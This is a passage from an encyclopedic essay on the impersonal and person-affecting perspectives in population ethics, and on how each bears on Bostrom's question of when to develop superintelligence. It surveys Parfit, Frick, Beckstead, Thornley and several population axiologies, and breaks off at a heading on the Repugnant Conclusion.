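# The Impersonal Perspective in Ethics: Counting Future People in Decisions about Superintelligence

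## What the impersonal perspective is and where Bostrom uses it

The impersonal perspective in ethics is a way of judging outcomes by the lives of everyone who might ever exist, with no extra weight for people alive now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term in his work on threats to humanity's survival, and contrasts it with a person-affecting perspective, in which what matters is how things go for existing people. The difference matters most for decisions that could either end human history or greatly lengthen it. Bostrom applies it above all to building superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field. Medicine designed by a superintelligence might keep people alive today from dying of old age, which gives somebody who considers only the living a reason to hurry. Somebody who counts all possible people has a reason to wait if waiting makes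 humanity more likely to survive.

The standard illustration of the impersonal perspective comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit assumed that each outcome is worse than the one before it and asked which of the two differences is greater. He believed that the difference between the 99% war and extinction is very much greater, though he thought most people would choose the difference between peace and the 99% war.

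Most people are right if we count only deaths. Of the eight billion people alive, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion, and extinction would kill only 80 million more. But this count leaves out everyone who would have descended from those 80 million. Civilization is a few thousand years old, and Parfit expected the Earth to stay habitable for at least another billion years. So nearly all the difference between the 99% war and extinction consists of people who would never exist, and whether that difference is vast or relatively modest depends on whether they count.

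Parfit thought that two quite different groups would agree that extinction is much worse than the 99% war. Utilitarians would regret the lost happiness. Others, who don't think of ethics as adding up happiness, would regret the end of science, art and moral progress, all of which might be at an early stage.

The comparison relies on the assumption that people could rebuild civilization after the 99% war and probably would. David Thorstad makes this assumption explicit when he retells the example in *High Risk, Low Reward*, which challenges the idea that reducing such risks has astronomical value. If the survivors never rebuilt, the 99% war would also destroy most of the future, and the gap that impressed Parfit would shrink.

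### What the terms mean

Possible people are people who will exist if we make some choices but not if we make others. The descendants of the 80 million survivors are possible people for anyone who could prevent the war or make it worse. The term is narrower than "future people", which also includes anyone who will be born whatever we do.

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) defines an existential risk as one that could either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or forever deprive it of most of what it could have achieved. Under the second half of this definition, a war that killed 99% of people would be an existential catastrophe if humanity never recovered, even though millions survived. So would a world that looks pleasant but has irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) describes this as one way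 a superintelligence could go wrong.

In the same paper, Bostrom gives his early definition of superintelligence as an intellect far better than the ablest humans at nearly everything, including scientific originality, wisdom and social skills. Deep Blue doesn't qualify because it is good only at chess. Corporations and the scientific community don't qualify either, because they aren't integrated enough to be single intellects and they do many things worse than one person can. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

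"Impersonal" here means that living people get no priority, not that people don't matter. On the impersonal perspective, the 7.92 billion deaths in the 99% war matter exactly as much as an equal loss to anyone else at any time. The person-affecting perspective is not selfish either, since it includes the interests of every living person, not just those of the person judging. Philosophers also use "person-affecting" for a family of views on which one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone. Bostrom's person-affecting perspective is a rather simple member of that family.

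### From Sidgwick to Parfit

The impartial part of the idea goes back at least to the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he wrote that, from the point of view of the universe, the good of one individual is no more important than the good of any other. He also held that when people live cannot affect the value of their happiness. A utilitarian should therefore care about future people as much as people alive now, except that our effects on future people are harder to foresee.

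Parfit defended the same neutrality about time with an example in which someone leaves broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, and a hundred years later it wounds a child. The harm is just as real even though the child had not been born when the glass was left there. For the same reason, he rejected economists' practice of discounting future harms at a fixed yearly rate. At five per cent, a single death next year would count for more than a billion deaths in 500 years.

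The child in the wood is an actual person, who exists whether or not anyone clears up the glass and whom the glass makes worse off. Somebody could agree with Parfit about all of this and still deny that it would be bad if no child were ever born to walk through the wood. Extinction raises this further question about possible people, since those it prevents never exist to be worse off. Parfit still took the doubt seriously in a late paper, *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, where he allowed that we may well doubt whether anything can be bad if it is bad for nobody.

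Parfit used "impersonal" more broadly than Bostrom does. In the concluding chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, he argued that our reasons for acting should become more impersonal in several ways, most of which have nothing to do with population. In one of his examples, each member of a group of torturers adds imperceptibly to the pain of each of a thousand victims, and together they inflict severe pain. Parfit concluded that it isn't enough to ask whether anyone has a complaint against a particular act. This conclusion extends fairly naturally to extinction, because people who never exist have no complaints either, but the extension needs its own argument. Parfit also did not simply adopt Sidgwick's standpoint, since he thought that an acceptable theory of rationality need not be Sidgwick's principle of impartial benevolence and could leave room for each person's own values.

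Parfit listed four requirements for a theory about future people, including that it solve the non-identity problem (our choices usually change who will be born), but wrote that he had failed to find a theory that met them all. So the impersonal perspective that Bostrom inherited was a line of argument that still lacked its central part, a theory about future people.

### Where Bostrom draws the distinction

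*Astronomical Waste* contrasts a standard utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, with a person-affecting one, though it doesn't use the word "impersonal". Bostrom argues that the standard utilitarian should put safety ahead of speed whenever the two conflict. An advanced civilization could support enormous numbers of happy people across the reachable universe, so every year of delay in getting there loses an enormous number of possible lives, which is a reason to develop technology quickly. But any delay that people could realistically cause would lose only a tiny share of those lives, while extinction would lose all of them.

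The person-affecting utilitarian needs humanity to survive and spread through space within the lifetimes of people alive now. Without rapid progress, those people will die of old age first. Bostrom therefore has the person-affecting utilitarian weigh the risk of death from old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills the species, a tension that also lies behind all of his later work on timing.

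He also argued that one need not be a utilitarian to accept the first argument. Someone who values friendship, noble character or beauty reaches the same conclusion, provided that they don't count a life for less because many others are also happy, or because it comes later. These conditions can be relaxed somewhat, because the future is so large that the conclusion still holds if only a significant part of what someone values adds up across lives in this way.

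Counting all possible people can favour haste as well as delay, as Bostrom's other 2003 paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, shows. Bostrom reasoned that humanity will probably have to face the risks of superintelligence sooner or later. If superintelligence comes first, it could help remove other existential risks, such as a war fought with advanced nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive the dangers of both. He concluded that the overall risk seems lowest if we build superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible. This argument doesn't depend on the lifespans of living people, but it does rest on the empirical assumption that waiting would not make superintelligence itself much safer.

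Ten years later, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) turned the utilitarian argument into a general policy. In it, Bostrom repeated Parfit's three outcomes and proposed a rule of thumb for anyone acting from an impersonal concern for humankind: maximise the probability of an outcome that contains no existential catastrophe. He acknowledged that the argument assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value does not depend on when it occurs or on whether the person already exists. Rejecting the third assumption means rejecting the impersonal perspective itself, but a reader can reject the second and keep the perspective.

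The two perspectives appear under their present names in chapter 14 of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he uses them to analyze technology policy. He first considers the questions from the impersonal perspective, then asks what changes if person-affecting considerations have weight. By this time he had changed his mind about the facts and thought the risk of building superintelligence would probably fall over several decades as researchers learned how to control it, so a later arrival might well be better. He kept his earlier point about nanotechnology in a weaker form, arguing that the order in which the technologies arrive may matter more than the date.

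Computer hardware is the chapter's clearest example of the two perspectives reaching opposite verdicts. Faster chips bring superintelligence sooner and let developers succeed with less understanding of what they are building. In *Superintelligence 27*, her reading-group notes on the chapter, Katja Grace summarises the impersonal verdict as "on balance, more hardware seems bad". Bostrom found faster hardware progress desirable from the person-affecting standpoint, because by default almost everyone now alive will be dead within a century. He illustrates this attitude by quoting a blog commenter who sees no reason to care about the world after their own death. The illustration is slightly unfair because the commenter's view is egoism, while a person-affecting evaluator also cares about the deaths of strangers.

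In the notes of *Superintelligence 27*, Grace adds that the person-affecting case for speed may weaken over time. Once people have even a modest chance of very long lives, the living have a great deal to lose in a catastrophe. Grace therefore argues that anyone who holds the person-affecting view and expects such a chance within their lifetime should be careful about trading safety for speed.

In the book's closing sentence, Bostrom calls the reduction of existential risk our principal moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective". Many readers forget that qualifier, which may be why his next major paper on the subject surprised some of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) adopts the person-affecting perspective and finds that existing people should often accept a high risk of catastrophe in order to get superintelligence soon. He leaves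 the impersonal analysis for future work, though he points out that most earlier studies of the trade-off were impersonal. He still regards existing people's interests as only one component of a complicated ethics, and thinks it useful to find out what that component implies by itself.

### How the definitions shift

In the 2026 paper, the options are to launch superintelligence now, launch it later, or never launch it. Bostrom treats the launch as a single event for simplicity, though he grants that the real process might be a gradual series of advances and deployments. When applied to these options, his definitions include slightly different groups of people.

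In *Superintelligence*, the impersonal perspective includes the claim that it is good to create new people with lives worth living, and the more of them the better. The 2026 definition drops this claim and only extends consideration to all the generations that may or may not come into existence depending on what we do. The later definition is preferable because someone can take the impersonal perspective without accepting the claim about numbers. For example, someone who ranks outcomes by the average quality of all the lives that are ever lived is as impartial as Sidgwick between the living and the unborn, yet thinks that adding a billion happy people makes things worse if they are slightly less happy than the average. The total view, on which the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being, combines two separate commitments, giving the living no priority and wanting as many happy lives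 as possible.

Bostrom's account of the person-affecting perspective has changed in how it treats people who are not yet born. In the 2003 version, our obligations are primarily to existing persons and "to those persons that will come to exist". The 2014 version covers people who already exist or will come to exist whether or not the proposed change goes ahead. The 2026 version covers only existing people.

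If governments delayed the launch for thirty years, a girl born ten years into the delay would be twenty on launch day. A failed launch would kill her, and a successful one might give her centuries of life. Under the 2026 definition, she does not count in today's decision because she does not exist today. She does not count under the 2014 definition either, because an immediate launch would have changed the world so much that her parents would almost certainly have had a different child, or none. The 2003 wording seems to include her, but who "will come to exist" depends on the decision we are trying to judge. Bostrom addressed this difficulty in a footnote, arguing that different courses of action would typically bring different people into existence, so in practice our choices make hardly any future people better or worse off. He made exceptions for fetuses and fertilized eggs.

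For a choice between launching now and launching much later, the three person-affecting definitions therefore give nearly the same result, and all of them exclude the girl. But if the governments reconsider the decision on her twentieth birthday, her interests will count in full, simply because time has passed and she now exists. On the impersonal perspective, her interests counted from the start, and so did those of the child who would have been born in her place.

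## Deciding whether people who may never exist count

To compare launch dates for superintelligence, we have to decide whether to count the people whose existence depends on the date. If they count, the loss from extinction this century includes all the lives that would have followed. Otherwise, the loss is only the remaining years of the living and whatever a successful launch would have added to them. Most of us already have an opinion about a much smaller version of this question, which comes up whenever a couple wonders whether to have a child.

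### The procreation asymmetry

Suppose a couple could have a child who would enjoy life and affect nobody else. Few people think the couple has a duty to have the child. The philosopher Jan Narveson discussed this opinion in a 1967 paper on utilitarianism and put it into a slogan in 1973: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, uses this idea to define person-affecting views as those on which, all else equal, we may create people who would have good lives but don't have to.

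This neutrality extends only to happy people. Almost everyone thinks it would be wrong for the couple to have a child who would suffer terribly with nothing to make up for it. Philosophers call this pair of views the procreation asymmetry. In *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, Frick (2014) describes it as the view that we have a strong moral reason not to create a person if their life would not be worth living, but no moral reason to create someone just because their life would be worth living. Frick distinguishes this from the claim that an extra miserable life makes the world worse but an extra happy one doesn't make it better. This second claim, about outcomes, matters more for a launch decision and is also easier to doubt, because it could be good that a child exists even if the parents had no duty to have the child and take on twenty years of work.

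Ordinary practice seems to fit the asymmetry. When governments estimate the value of safer roads, they count the people the roads will save but not those people's descendants, whose total well-being would generally be much greater. Frick takes this example from John Broome, who argued against the intuition of neutrality for almost fifteen years and admitted that he still felt drawn to it.

The oldest argument for neutrality has two premises. The first is that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. The second is that existing can't be better for a person than never existing, because if she had never existed, there would have been nobody for whom that was worse. It follows that adding a happy child doesn't make things better if it benefits nobody else. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, traces this argument to Narveson's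 1967 paper and grants that the first premise explains a lot, including why many people see nothing good in achieving equality by making the better-off worse off. But suppose a child would live for a few years in pain that nobody could relieve. Never existing would not have been better for that child either, so the two premises imply that it isn't worse if the child exists, which almost nobody can accept.

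Someone who wants to keep the asymmetry therefore needs a different argument, and Frick thinks it must answer two questions. Why do we have reason to benefit existing people, for example by saving their lives, but none to benefit people by creating them? And if a possible child's misery counts against creating it, why doesn't a possible child's happiness count in favour? Our reasons against creating miserable people seem just as strong as our reasons against making existing people miserable, so the argument must explain why creation makes such a difference to benefits alone. The general claim that harms matter more than benefits doesn't explain this.

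In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit argued that nobody could explain why the suffering of people who may never exist should count when their happiness does not. Suppose Sam would exist and suffer for fifty years. This would be bad for Sam, even though there would have been no Sam to be better off if he had never existed. Parfit saw no reason to treat happy lives differently, and concluded that being alive can benefit us even though never existing would have harmed no one. At most, he thought, our reasons not to harm people are stronger than our reasons to benefit them, which is a difference of degree.

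### Parfit's non-identity problem

The non-identity problem is more serious for anyone who doesn't count possible people, because it affects even choices that aren't about how many people there should be. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, starts from the fact that each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm. If your parents had conceived a month earlier or later, they would have had a different child.

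In his first example, a fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a baby. She gives the child a bad start in life, though the child's life is still worth living. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, and this one would never have existed. Her decision therefore isn't worse for this child, and we can't give the natural objection that waiting would have been better for her child. If we still think she should have waited, we need another reason.

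Parfit then applied the same reasoning to a whole society. A community must choose whether to conserve certain resources or deplete them. Depletion would make life slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many centuries, though still worth living. It would also change the details of people's lives, including whom they marry and when they conceive. The proportion of later people who owe their existence to the policy would grow until, after a century or two, it included everyone in the community. (Parfit suggests asking how many of us could truly say that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways or cars.)

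If the community had conserved the resources, the people who have to live without them would therefore never have existed. Their lives are worth living, so Depletion isn't worse for them, and it is better for the people alive when the community chooses. Since it isn't worse for anyone who ever lives, anyone who believes that what is bad must be bad for someone has to conclude that there is no objection to it. Parfit found this conclusion very hard to believe, as do most people who consider the case.

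Some people reply that Depletion violates the rights of those who come later. Parfit doubted that this could be the whole objection. He described a man who wrote angrily to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother had been fourteen when he was born, and his early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive. If the complaint on his behalf were that he had a right to a better start, he could waive that right. And in one version of Depletion, the later people are still much better off than we are. It would be odd to claim that they have a right to be even better off when they could not have been.

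Parfit's principle Q seems to explain our objection. According to Q, if two outcomes contain the same number of people, the one where people have a lower quality of life is worse, whether or not the same people exist in both. But someone could accept Q and still think that a bad effect matters more when it makes particular people worse off. Parfit's two medical programmes test this belief.

The programmes deal with two rare conditions in women, each of which causes the same disability in their children. Doctors can treat one condition during pregnancy. They can't treat the other, but it always disappears within two months, so a woman who has it only needs to delay conception. There is only enough money to test for one, and either programme would result in 1,000 children a year without the disability in place of 1,000 with it. Whichever programme the planners cancel, 1,000 disabled children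 will be born each year. Doctors could have cured these children if the cancelled programme was pregnancy testing, but if it was preconception testing, the children would never have existed had it gone ahead.

Parfit judged the programmes equally worthwhile. The children whom doctors could have cured would not know that a cure had been possible, so they would be no worse off than the others and would have no stronger claim to help. If preconception testing prevented a few more cases, it would be the better programme. These judgements reflect his No-Difference View, that the objection to a bad effect is just as strong when the effect is worse for nobody.

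Parfit originally assumed that most people would accept his No-Difference View. In his last paper he acknowledged that many instead hold what he called a Two-Tier View, on which bad effects that are worse for nobody matter, but matter less. The philosopher David Boonin rejects the No-Difference View more completely. As Parfit describes his position, Boonin accepts that a choice can make the world much worse but denies that it can be wrong if it is worse for nobody. He applies this even to an energy policy that slightly raises our standard of living and kills tens of thousands of people five centuries later. Boonin finds this conclusion implausible but thinks all the alternatives are worse, and he points out that most of us don't think it wrong to keep a small sum of money that could have saved a distant child. Parfit replied that this comparison depends on what we would have to give up, and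 that if we could avoid making things much worse without any sacrifice by anyone, it would be wrong not to.

### What a launch date changes

Superintelligence would probably change daily life more than railways did, and faster. If governments moved the launch by ten years, different people would be born from about the earlier date onwards. Apart from anyone alive today who was still living, almost everyone alive a century or two later would be someone who would not have been born under the other date. So almost no distant person would be better or worse off because of the date.

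Bostrom relied on this point in his 2003 footnote about who will come to exist. He held that the person-affecting view could in principle count people's well-being whenever they live, including in the past or future. But our choices mostly affect which future people will exist, and he concluded that, on this view, such effects provide "no general moral reasons for action".

Suppose a hurried launch would leave humanity with bad institutions for thousands of years, while a careful launch ten years later would lead to much better lives for the same number of people. This case has the same structure as Depletion. According to the No-Difference View, we have just as much reason to avoid the hurried launch as we would if the same people were going to live either way.

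If the hurried launch would instead kill everyone, Q no longer applies, because it covers only outcomes with equal numbers of people. Someone can accept everything Parfit said about the medical programmes and remain neutral about whether there are any future people. The non-identity problem gives us a reason to care how well possible people would live if there are going to be some, but we need a further argument to show that their absence would be bad. Parfit knew this, and called the missing principle Theory X.

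Parfit's last paper contains an example that applies uncomfortably well to superintelligence. Suppose we discover how to live for a thousand years, by a method that makes us unable to have children, and everybody chooses it. When we die, human history ends. Nobody is worse off, so on a strict person-affecting view nothing has gone wrong. Parfit thought this would probably be very much worse than humanity's survival, because the benefit to us would be much smaller than the benefit to all the people who would otherwise have lived.

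The principle behind this judgement was new for Parfit. In 1984 he had defended Q as an impersonal principle, one that makes no appeal to what is good or bad for particular people, and he now called this a bad mistake. According to his Wide Principle, an outcome is in one way worse if it benefits people less than another outcome would have, even if the two outcomes benefit different people. Someone who accepts this principle counts possible people as fully as Bostrom's impersonal evaluator does, but for their own sakes. Parfit had earlier rejected such principles because they seemed to lead to the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with very good lives.

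### Restricting whose well-being counts

Philosophers who want to keep Narveson's neutrality have usually tried to restrict whose well-being counts. Frick tests several restrictions on the same case. A woman has decided to have a child. Without any sacrifice on her part, she can have either X, who would be moderately happy, or Y, a different child who would be very happy. Nearly everyone thinks she has a strong reason to choose Y. The table shows what each view implies about this choice, and about the miserable and happy children of the procreation asymmetry.

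| View | Whose well-being counts | Reason not to create a miserable child? | Reason to create a happy child? | Reason to choose Y over X? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism | People alive now | No | No | No |
| Actualism | People who ever live, given what we choose | Yes | No | No |
| Asymmetrical necessitarianism | People who will exist whatever we choose, plus anyone's suffering | Yes | No | No |
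| Comparativism | People who exist in both of the outcomes we are comparing | No, unless we add an exception for bad lives | No | No |
| Wide views that keep Narveson's neutrality | Possible people too, when we are choosing which of them to create | Yes | No | Yes |
| Parfit's Wide Principle | Everyone who would exist in either outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Presentism is the simplest of these views. Bostrom's 2026 definition of the person-affecting perspective has the same form, although he offers it as only one part of ethics. A presentist cannot object on behalf of a child who will predictably be born next year into a life of agony. If presentism were the whole of ethics, launching a superintelligence that benefited everyone alive today and led to misery for everyone born later would not be wrong.

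Actualists handle the miserable child better, because it would be an actual person if we created it. But which people are actual depends on what we do. Suppose you must create either J, who would live in agony for 25 years, or K, who would do so for 50. Creating J is surely less bad. But if you create J, then on their view only J's interests count, and since creating K would not have been bad for J, you should have created K. If you create K, then by the same reasoning you should have created J. Frick objects that an actualist would have to know what she was going to do before she could know what she ought to do.

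Necessitarians avoid this circle by counting only people who will exist whatever we choose. The version in the table, which Ben Bradley has discussed without endorsing, also counts everyone's suffering. But whether X or Y exists depends on what the woman chooses, so on this view she has no reason to prefer Y. For a launch decision, the people who will exist whatever we choose are those already alive and those who will be born very soon.

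Comparativists reach the same result by comparing outcomes two at a time. X exists in only one of them, so there is nothing to compare. Many person-affecting theories, including those of Melinda Roberts and Teruji Thomas, also define harm by comparison, so that an act harms someone if and only if it leaves them worse off than they could have been. X could not have been better off, so choosing the outcome in which X exists harms nobody.

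### Making the reasons conditional

Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, argues that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence. He compares having children with making promises. If you make a promise you should keep it, but this gives you no reason to make promises just to keep them. Frick thinks that presentists, actualists and necessitarians have all changed the wrong part of the total view, because they still assume that if somebody's well-being matters, we have a reason to bring it about, and disagree only about whose well-being matters.

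Frick's reason has roughly the form "if you create a person, make sure that the person's life is worth living". You comply with it equally well by creating nobody or by creating someone happy, and you fail only if you create someone miserable. This gives both halves of the asymmetry without excluding anyone. For the choice between X and Y, Frick adds a Selection Requirement, under which someone who must create one of two possible people has a reason to create the one for whom they can better meet the moral standard that would then apply. The woman should therefore choose Y.

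If we extend the requirement from single children to whole populations, it favours the careful launch over the hurried one whenever both lead to a populated future. It gives us no reason, for the sake of possible people, to prefer either launch to extinction. In the last chapter of his dissertation, Frick argues that the asymmetry is still compatible with a moral concern for humanity's long-term survival, partly because humanity has value for its own sake. But this kind of reason need not grow in proportion to the number of future lives, so it might support a long delay much less strongly than the impersonal perspective does.

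Frick's theory has attracted a lot of criticism. Aaron (2022) argues that the supposed analogies with procreation fail, and that even if beneficence means acting for people's sakes, it doesn't follow that we have no reason to create happy people. According to *Against Conditional Beneficence*, Frick conflates two distinctions when he contrasts reasons that concern states of affairs with reasons that concern the people in them. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, also criticise the theory, but consider it more plausible than earlier accounts. Aaron (2023), in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, offers an alternative that tries to explain both puzzles together.

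Roberts defends the asymmetry in another way, by asking who the victims are. A miserable child can complain that we created them, but nobody exists to complain if we don't create a happy child. Beckstead replies that we could just as well ask who the beneficiaries are. A happy child can be glad that we created them, but nobody exists to be glad if we don't create a miserable child. He sees no theoretical reason to count complaints but not gratitude. Parfit replied similarly, though he conceded that it may be more important to avoid giving people grounds for regret than to give them grounds for gratitude.

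### Risky lives and extinction

Beckstead's main objections concern risk and extinction, so they are especially relevant to a launch. In one of his cases, a mother has two options for a child she has not yet conceived. One gives the child a 99.99% chance of a rich and flourishing life and a 0.01% chance of a life not worth living. The other guarantees a life that is neither good nor bad. The gamble seems far better. But if the prospect of a bad life is a reason not to create someone, while the prospect of a good life is no reason to create them, the gamble has a possible downside and no upside, so the mother should choose the neutral life.

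A defender could apply the asymmetry to a child's overall prospects instead of to each possible outcome, so that the mother does nothing bad as long as her child's prospects are good. Beckstead has two replies. First, this view makes it neutral to do something that might turn out badly and could not turn out well, which seems inconsistent. Second, we can change the case so that a different child would be born in each outcome, and then no single child has good prospects. A launch is like this changed case, since how it turns out would affect who is born afterwards.

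Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* may have the best answer to the mother's problem. He holds that suffering in a possible life gives us a reason that can require us not to create that life, while happiness in it gives us a reason that can permit us to create it but can't require us to. The mother may then take the gamble because the likely happiness justifies the small risk. This view clears ordinary parents of wrongdoing, but it still doesn't require anyone to prevent extinction for the sake of possible people.

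In another of Beckstead's cases, everyone decides not to have children and is slightly better off for it, and humanity dies out. A strict person-affecting evaluator can find nothing wrong with this. The view has a worse implication if it also counts bad lives. Compare extinction with a future in which nearly everybody has an excellent life and a very small percentage have a painful disease that makes life not worth living. Only the bad lives count, so extinction comes out better. Anyone who applied this view to a launch decision would treat the whole future as bad overall, however well it was likely to go.

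The obvious compromise is to give possible people some weight, but less than existing people. Beckstead argues that no single weight works well:

- With a weight of 50%, Parfit's pregnancy testing would be twice as good as preconception testing, although the two programmes seem about equally worthwhile.
- With a weight of 5% on good lives and full weight on bad ones, a 95% chance of a life worth 100 and a 5% chance of a life worth −100 comes to 0.95 × 100 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 100 = −0.25, so a gamble that most parents would gladly take is a bad one.
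- With a weight of 5% on both, it would be better to create a child in agony than to let an existing person suffer something much milder.

He adds that even a weight of 1% would leave the far future very important, because so many people might live in it. Someone who wants the interests of the living to decide the launch date therefore needs more than a modest discount.

In Beckstead's view, possible people count equally. Suppose a philanthropist can pay either for operations that restore the sight of ten people, or for couples to have ten children they would not otherwise have had. The children would have sight and everything else a good life contains, so if they count equally, paying the couples seems better. Most people would fund the operations. Beckstead accepts that the case for paying the couples is hard to believe, but finds it easier to believe than that extinction would be no loss.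 His survey leaves out several theories, including unpublished work by Ralf Bader and the theory in Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*. Meacham claims to meet all four of Parfit's requirements for a theory about future people.

### Thornley's dilemma

Gaps like these led Thornley to look for an argument against every person-affecting view at once. Most earlier objections, including those of Beckstead and Hilary Greaves, targeted particular theories, and defenders could respond by inventing new theories. Thornley starts with a choice between creating Amy, with a barely good life at level 1, and creating Bobby, with a wonderful life at level 100. Narrow views permit either choice, while wide views require us to create Bobby.

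To test narrow views, Thornley adds the option of creating both Amy and Bobby at level 10. There are now three things that a defender of a narrow view could say, and each has a cost:

- If we may still create Amy alone at level 1, we may reject an option that is better for Amy, gives Bobby a good life and leaves them perfectly equal.
- If we may create both at level 10, we may reduce Bobby's life from 100 to 10 in order to add somebody with a mediocre life. Even the total view forbids this, since 20 is less than 100.
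- If we must create Bobby alone, adding an option that it would be wrong to choose has made it wrong to create Amy alone, which was permissible before.

Thornley compares the last of these to a joke about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie instead of blueberry, then switched to blueberry when he heard that there was also cherry. A defender can reply that the new option is more relevant than the cherry pie, because it means that Amy could have been better off, which gives her a complaint about life at level 1. Thornley responds that her complaint supports creating both of them at level 10, but not creating Bobby alone, since Amy would then have no life at all.

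The test for wide views uses two levers. Pulling the first creates Amy at level 1, and pulling the second prevents Bobby from existing at level 100. If a rope ties the levers together, we must pull both or neither, and on a wide view it is wrong to pull both. Now suppose we cut the rope and decide about the levers one at a time. Creating Amy seems harmless, because we can still create Bobby afterwards. Once Amy exists, we only have to decide whether to create Bobby, and we are supposed to be neutral about creating happy people. But if we create Amy and then decline to create Bobby, the result is the same as if we had pulled both levers while they were tied together, which was wrong.

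A defender of a wide view must say that the rope makes a moral difference, that it was wrong to create Amy, or that, having created Amy, we must now create Bobby. The last option implies that before advising a friend on whether to have another child, you would need to know how happy her earlier children are. One reply is that permissibility depends on which options are still open, and that any mistake lay in creating Amy while planning not to create Bobby. Thornley doubts that a plan can make an act wrong when the plan is morally neutral and doesn't affect Amy or Bobby.

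The levers are artificial, but governments that postpone a launch year by year also choose in sequence, and some people who were merely possible at the start will be alive for the later decisions. Thornley concludes that if person-affecting views are false, individuals and governments should probably do more to reduce the risk of extinction this century. The inference is only probable because one can reject person-affecting views without accepting the total view, and the alternatives differ in how much value they give to future lives.

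### Doing without a single scale

Nearly all of these objections assume that a theory should tell us what is best for existing and possible people together. A defender of the person-affecting perspective can reject this assumption by arguing that ethics is about people's interests and goals, and that nothing is valuable independently of them. On this view, we can try to serve everyone's interests equally when we know who will exist, but there is no fixed set of interests to serve when our choice determines how many people there will be and what they will want. We can look at such a choice from the standpoint of existing people or from that of possible people, and there may be no correct way to combine the two.

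Somebody who reasons like this may devote most of their effort to people who exist or will exist anyway, and accept only minimal duties to possible people. They should not create miserable lives, or create a much worse-off person when they could just as easily create a better-off one. On this view, creating Amy at level 1 when it was equally easy to create Bobby at level 100 would be careless, but it would not be a loss of 99 units to weigh against everything else. They resemble a parent who works mainly for humanity at large but still makes sure that their own children are all right.

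This defence explains why person-affecting views give untidy answers about possible people, since these views were never meant to say what is best for possible people. But it depends on denying that outcomes can be good or bad independently of anyone's goals, which Parfit and Beckstead would not accept. It also leaves the minimal duties vague. They might require a delay of a few weeks that greatly improved the lives of everyone born after the launch, because the sacrifice would be small, but they would not require a delay of decades during which many living people would die. Nor do the minimal duties rule out extinction, since creating nobody is neither cruel nor careless towards possible people.

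The defence also doesn't show that the impersonal perspective is mistaken. If there is no correct way to combine the two standpoints, somebody who gives possible people full weight is as reasonable as somebody who gives them the minimum. Each can follow their own view when deciding whether to have children or where to give money, but they have to share one launch date, so they would have to compromise on it.

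## Choosing how to add up present and future lives

Somebody who decides that possible people count must still decide how to combine their lives into a judgement about which outcome is better. If ten people will live whatever we do, the total view and the average view always agree, because dividing two totals by ten can't change which is larger. But the date we launch a superintelligence could make the difference between extinction and trillions of people, and when numbers vary this much, the outcome with the greater total can easily have the lower average. Philosophers call a ranking of outcomes that may contain different numbers of people, and different people, a population axiology. Greaves explains in *Population axiology* that our beliefs about cases with a fixed number of people don't settle which axiology is right.

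People who reject utilitarianism still face this choice. Greaves argues that any plausible moral theory needs some account of which outcomes are better, even if it also includes rights or lets people favour their own projects.

### Five population axiologies

To state the main views, we need only two quantities. Let n be the number of people who ever live in an outcome, and let a be their average lifetime well-being. A life at level zero is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it, and lives above zero are worth living. The value V of the outcome is then:

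- On the total view, V = n × a.
- On the average view, V = a.
- On critical-level views, V = n × (a − c), where c is a positive constant. An extra life makes the outcome better only if it is above c.
- On variable-value views, V = a × g(n), where g grows with the population, but more and more slowly, and never passes a certain ceiling. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed g(n) = 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹, with k between 0 and 1. This behaves like the total view for small populations and like the average view for large ones.

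Critical-range views replace the single level c with a range of levels. In a common version, one outcome is better than another if its n × (a − c) is greater for every c in the range. If it is greater for some values of c and smaller for others, neither outcome is better and they aren't equally good, so philosophers call them incommensurable. *The structure of critical sets* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2025) examines how these ranges work, partly to clear up misunderstandings in earlier research.

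The table applies four of the formulas to six small populations.

| Population | Total | Average | Critical level (c = 3) | Variable value (k = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10 people at 10 | 100 | 10 | 70 | 65 |
| B: 20 people at 10 | 200 | 10 | 140 | 88 |
| C: A plus 30 people at 1 | 130 | 3.25 | 10 | 32 |
| D: A plus 1 person at −1 | 99 | 9 | 66 | 62 |
| E: 300 people at 4 | 1,200 | 4 | 300 | 40 |
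| Z: 300 people at 1 | 300 | 1 | −600 | 10 |

No two columns give the same order. E comes first on the total and critical-level views, A and B tie for first on the average view, and B alone comes first on the variable-value view. Z comes second on the total view and last on the other three. On a critical-range view with levels from 0 to 3, E is still best and B is better than A, C and D, but Z is incommensurable with everything except E.

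### The Repugnant Conclusion

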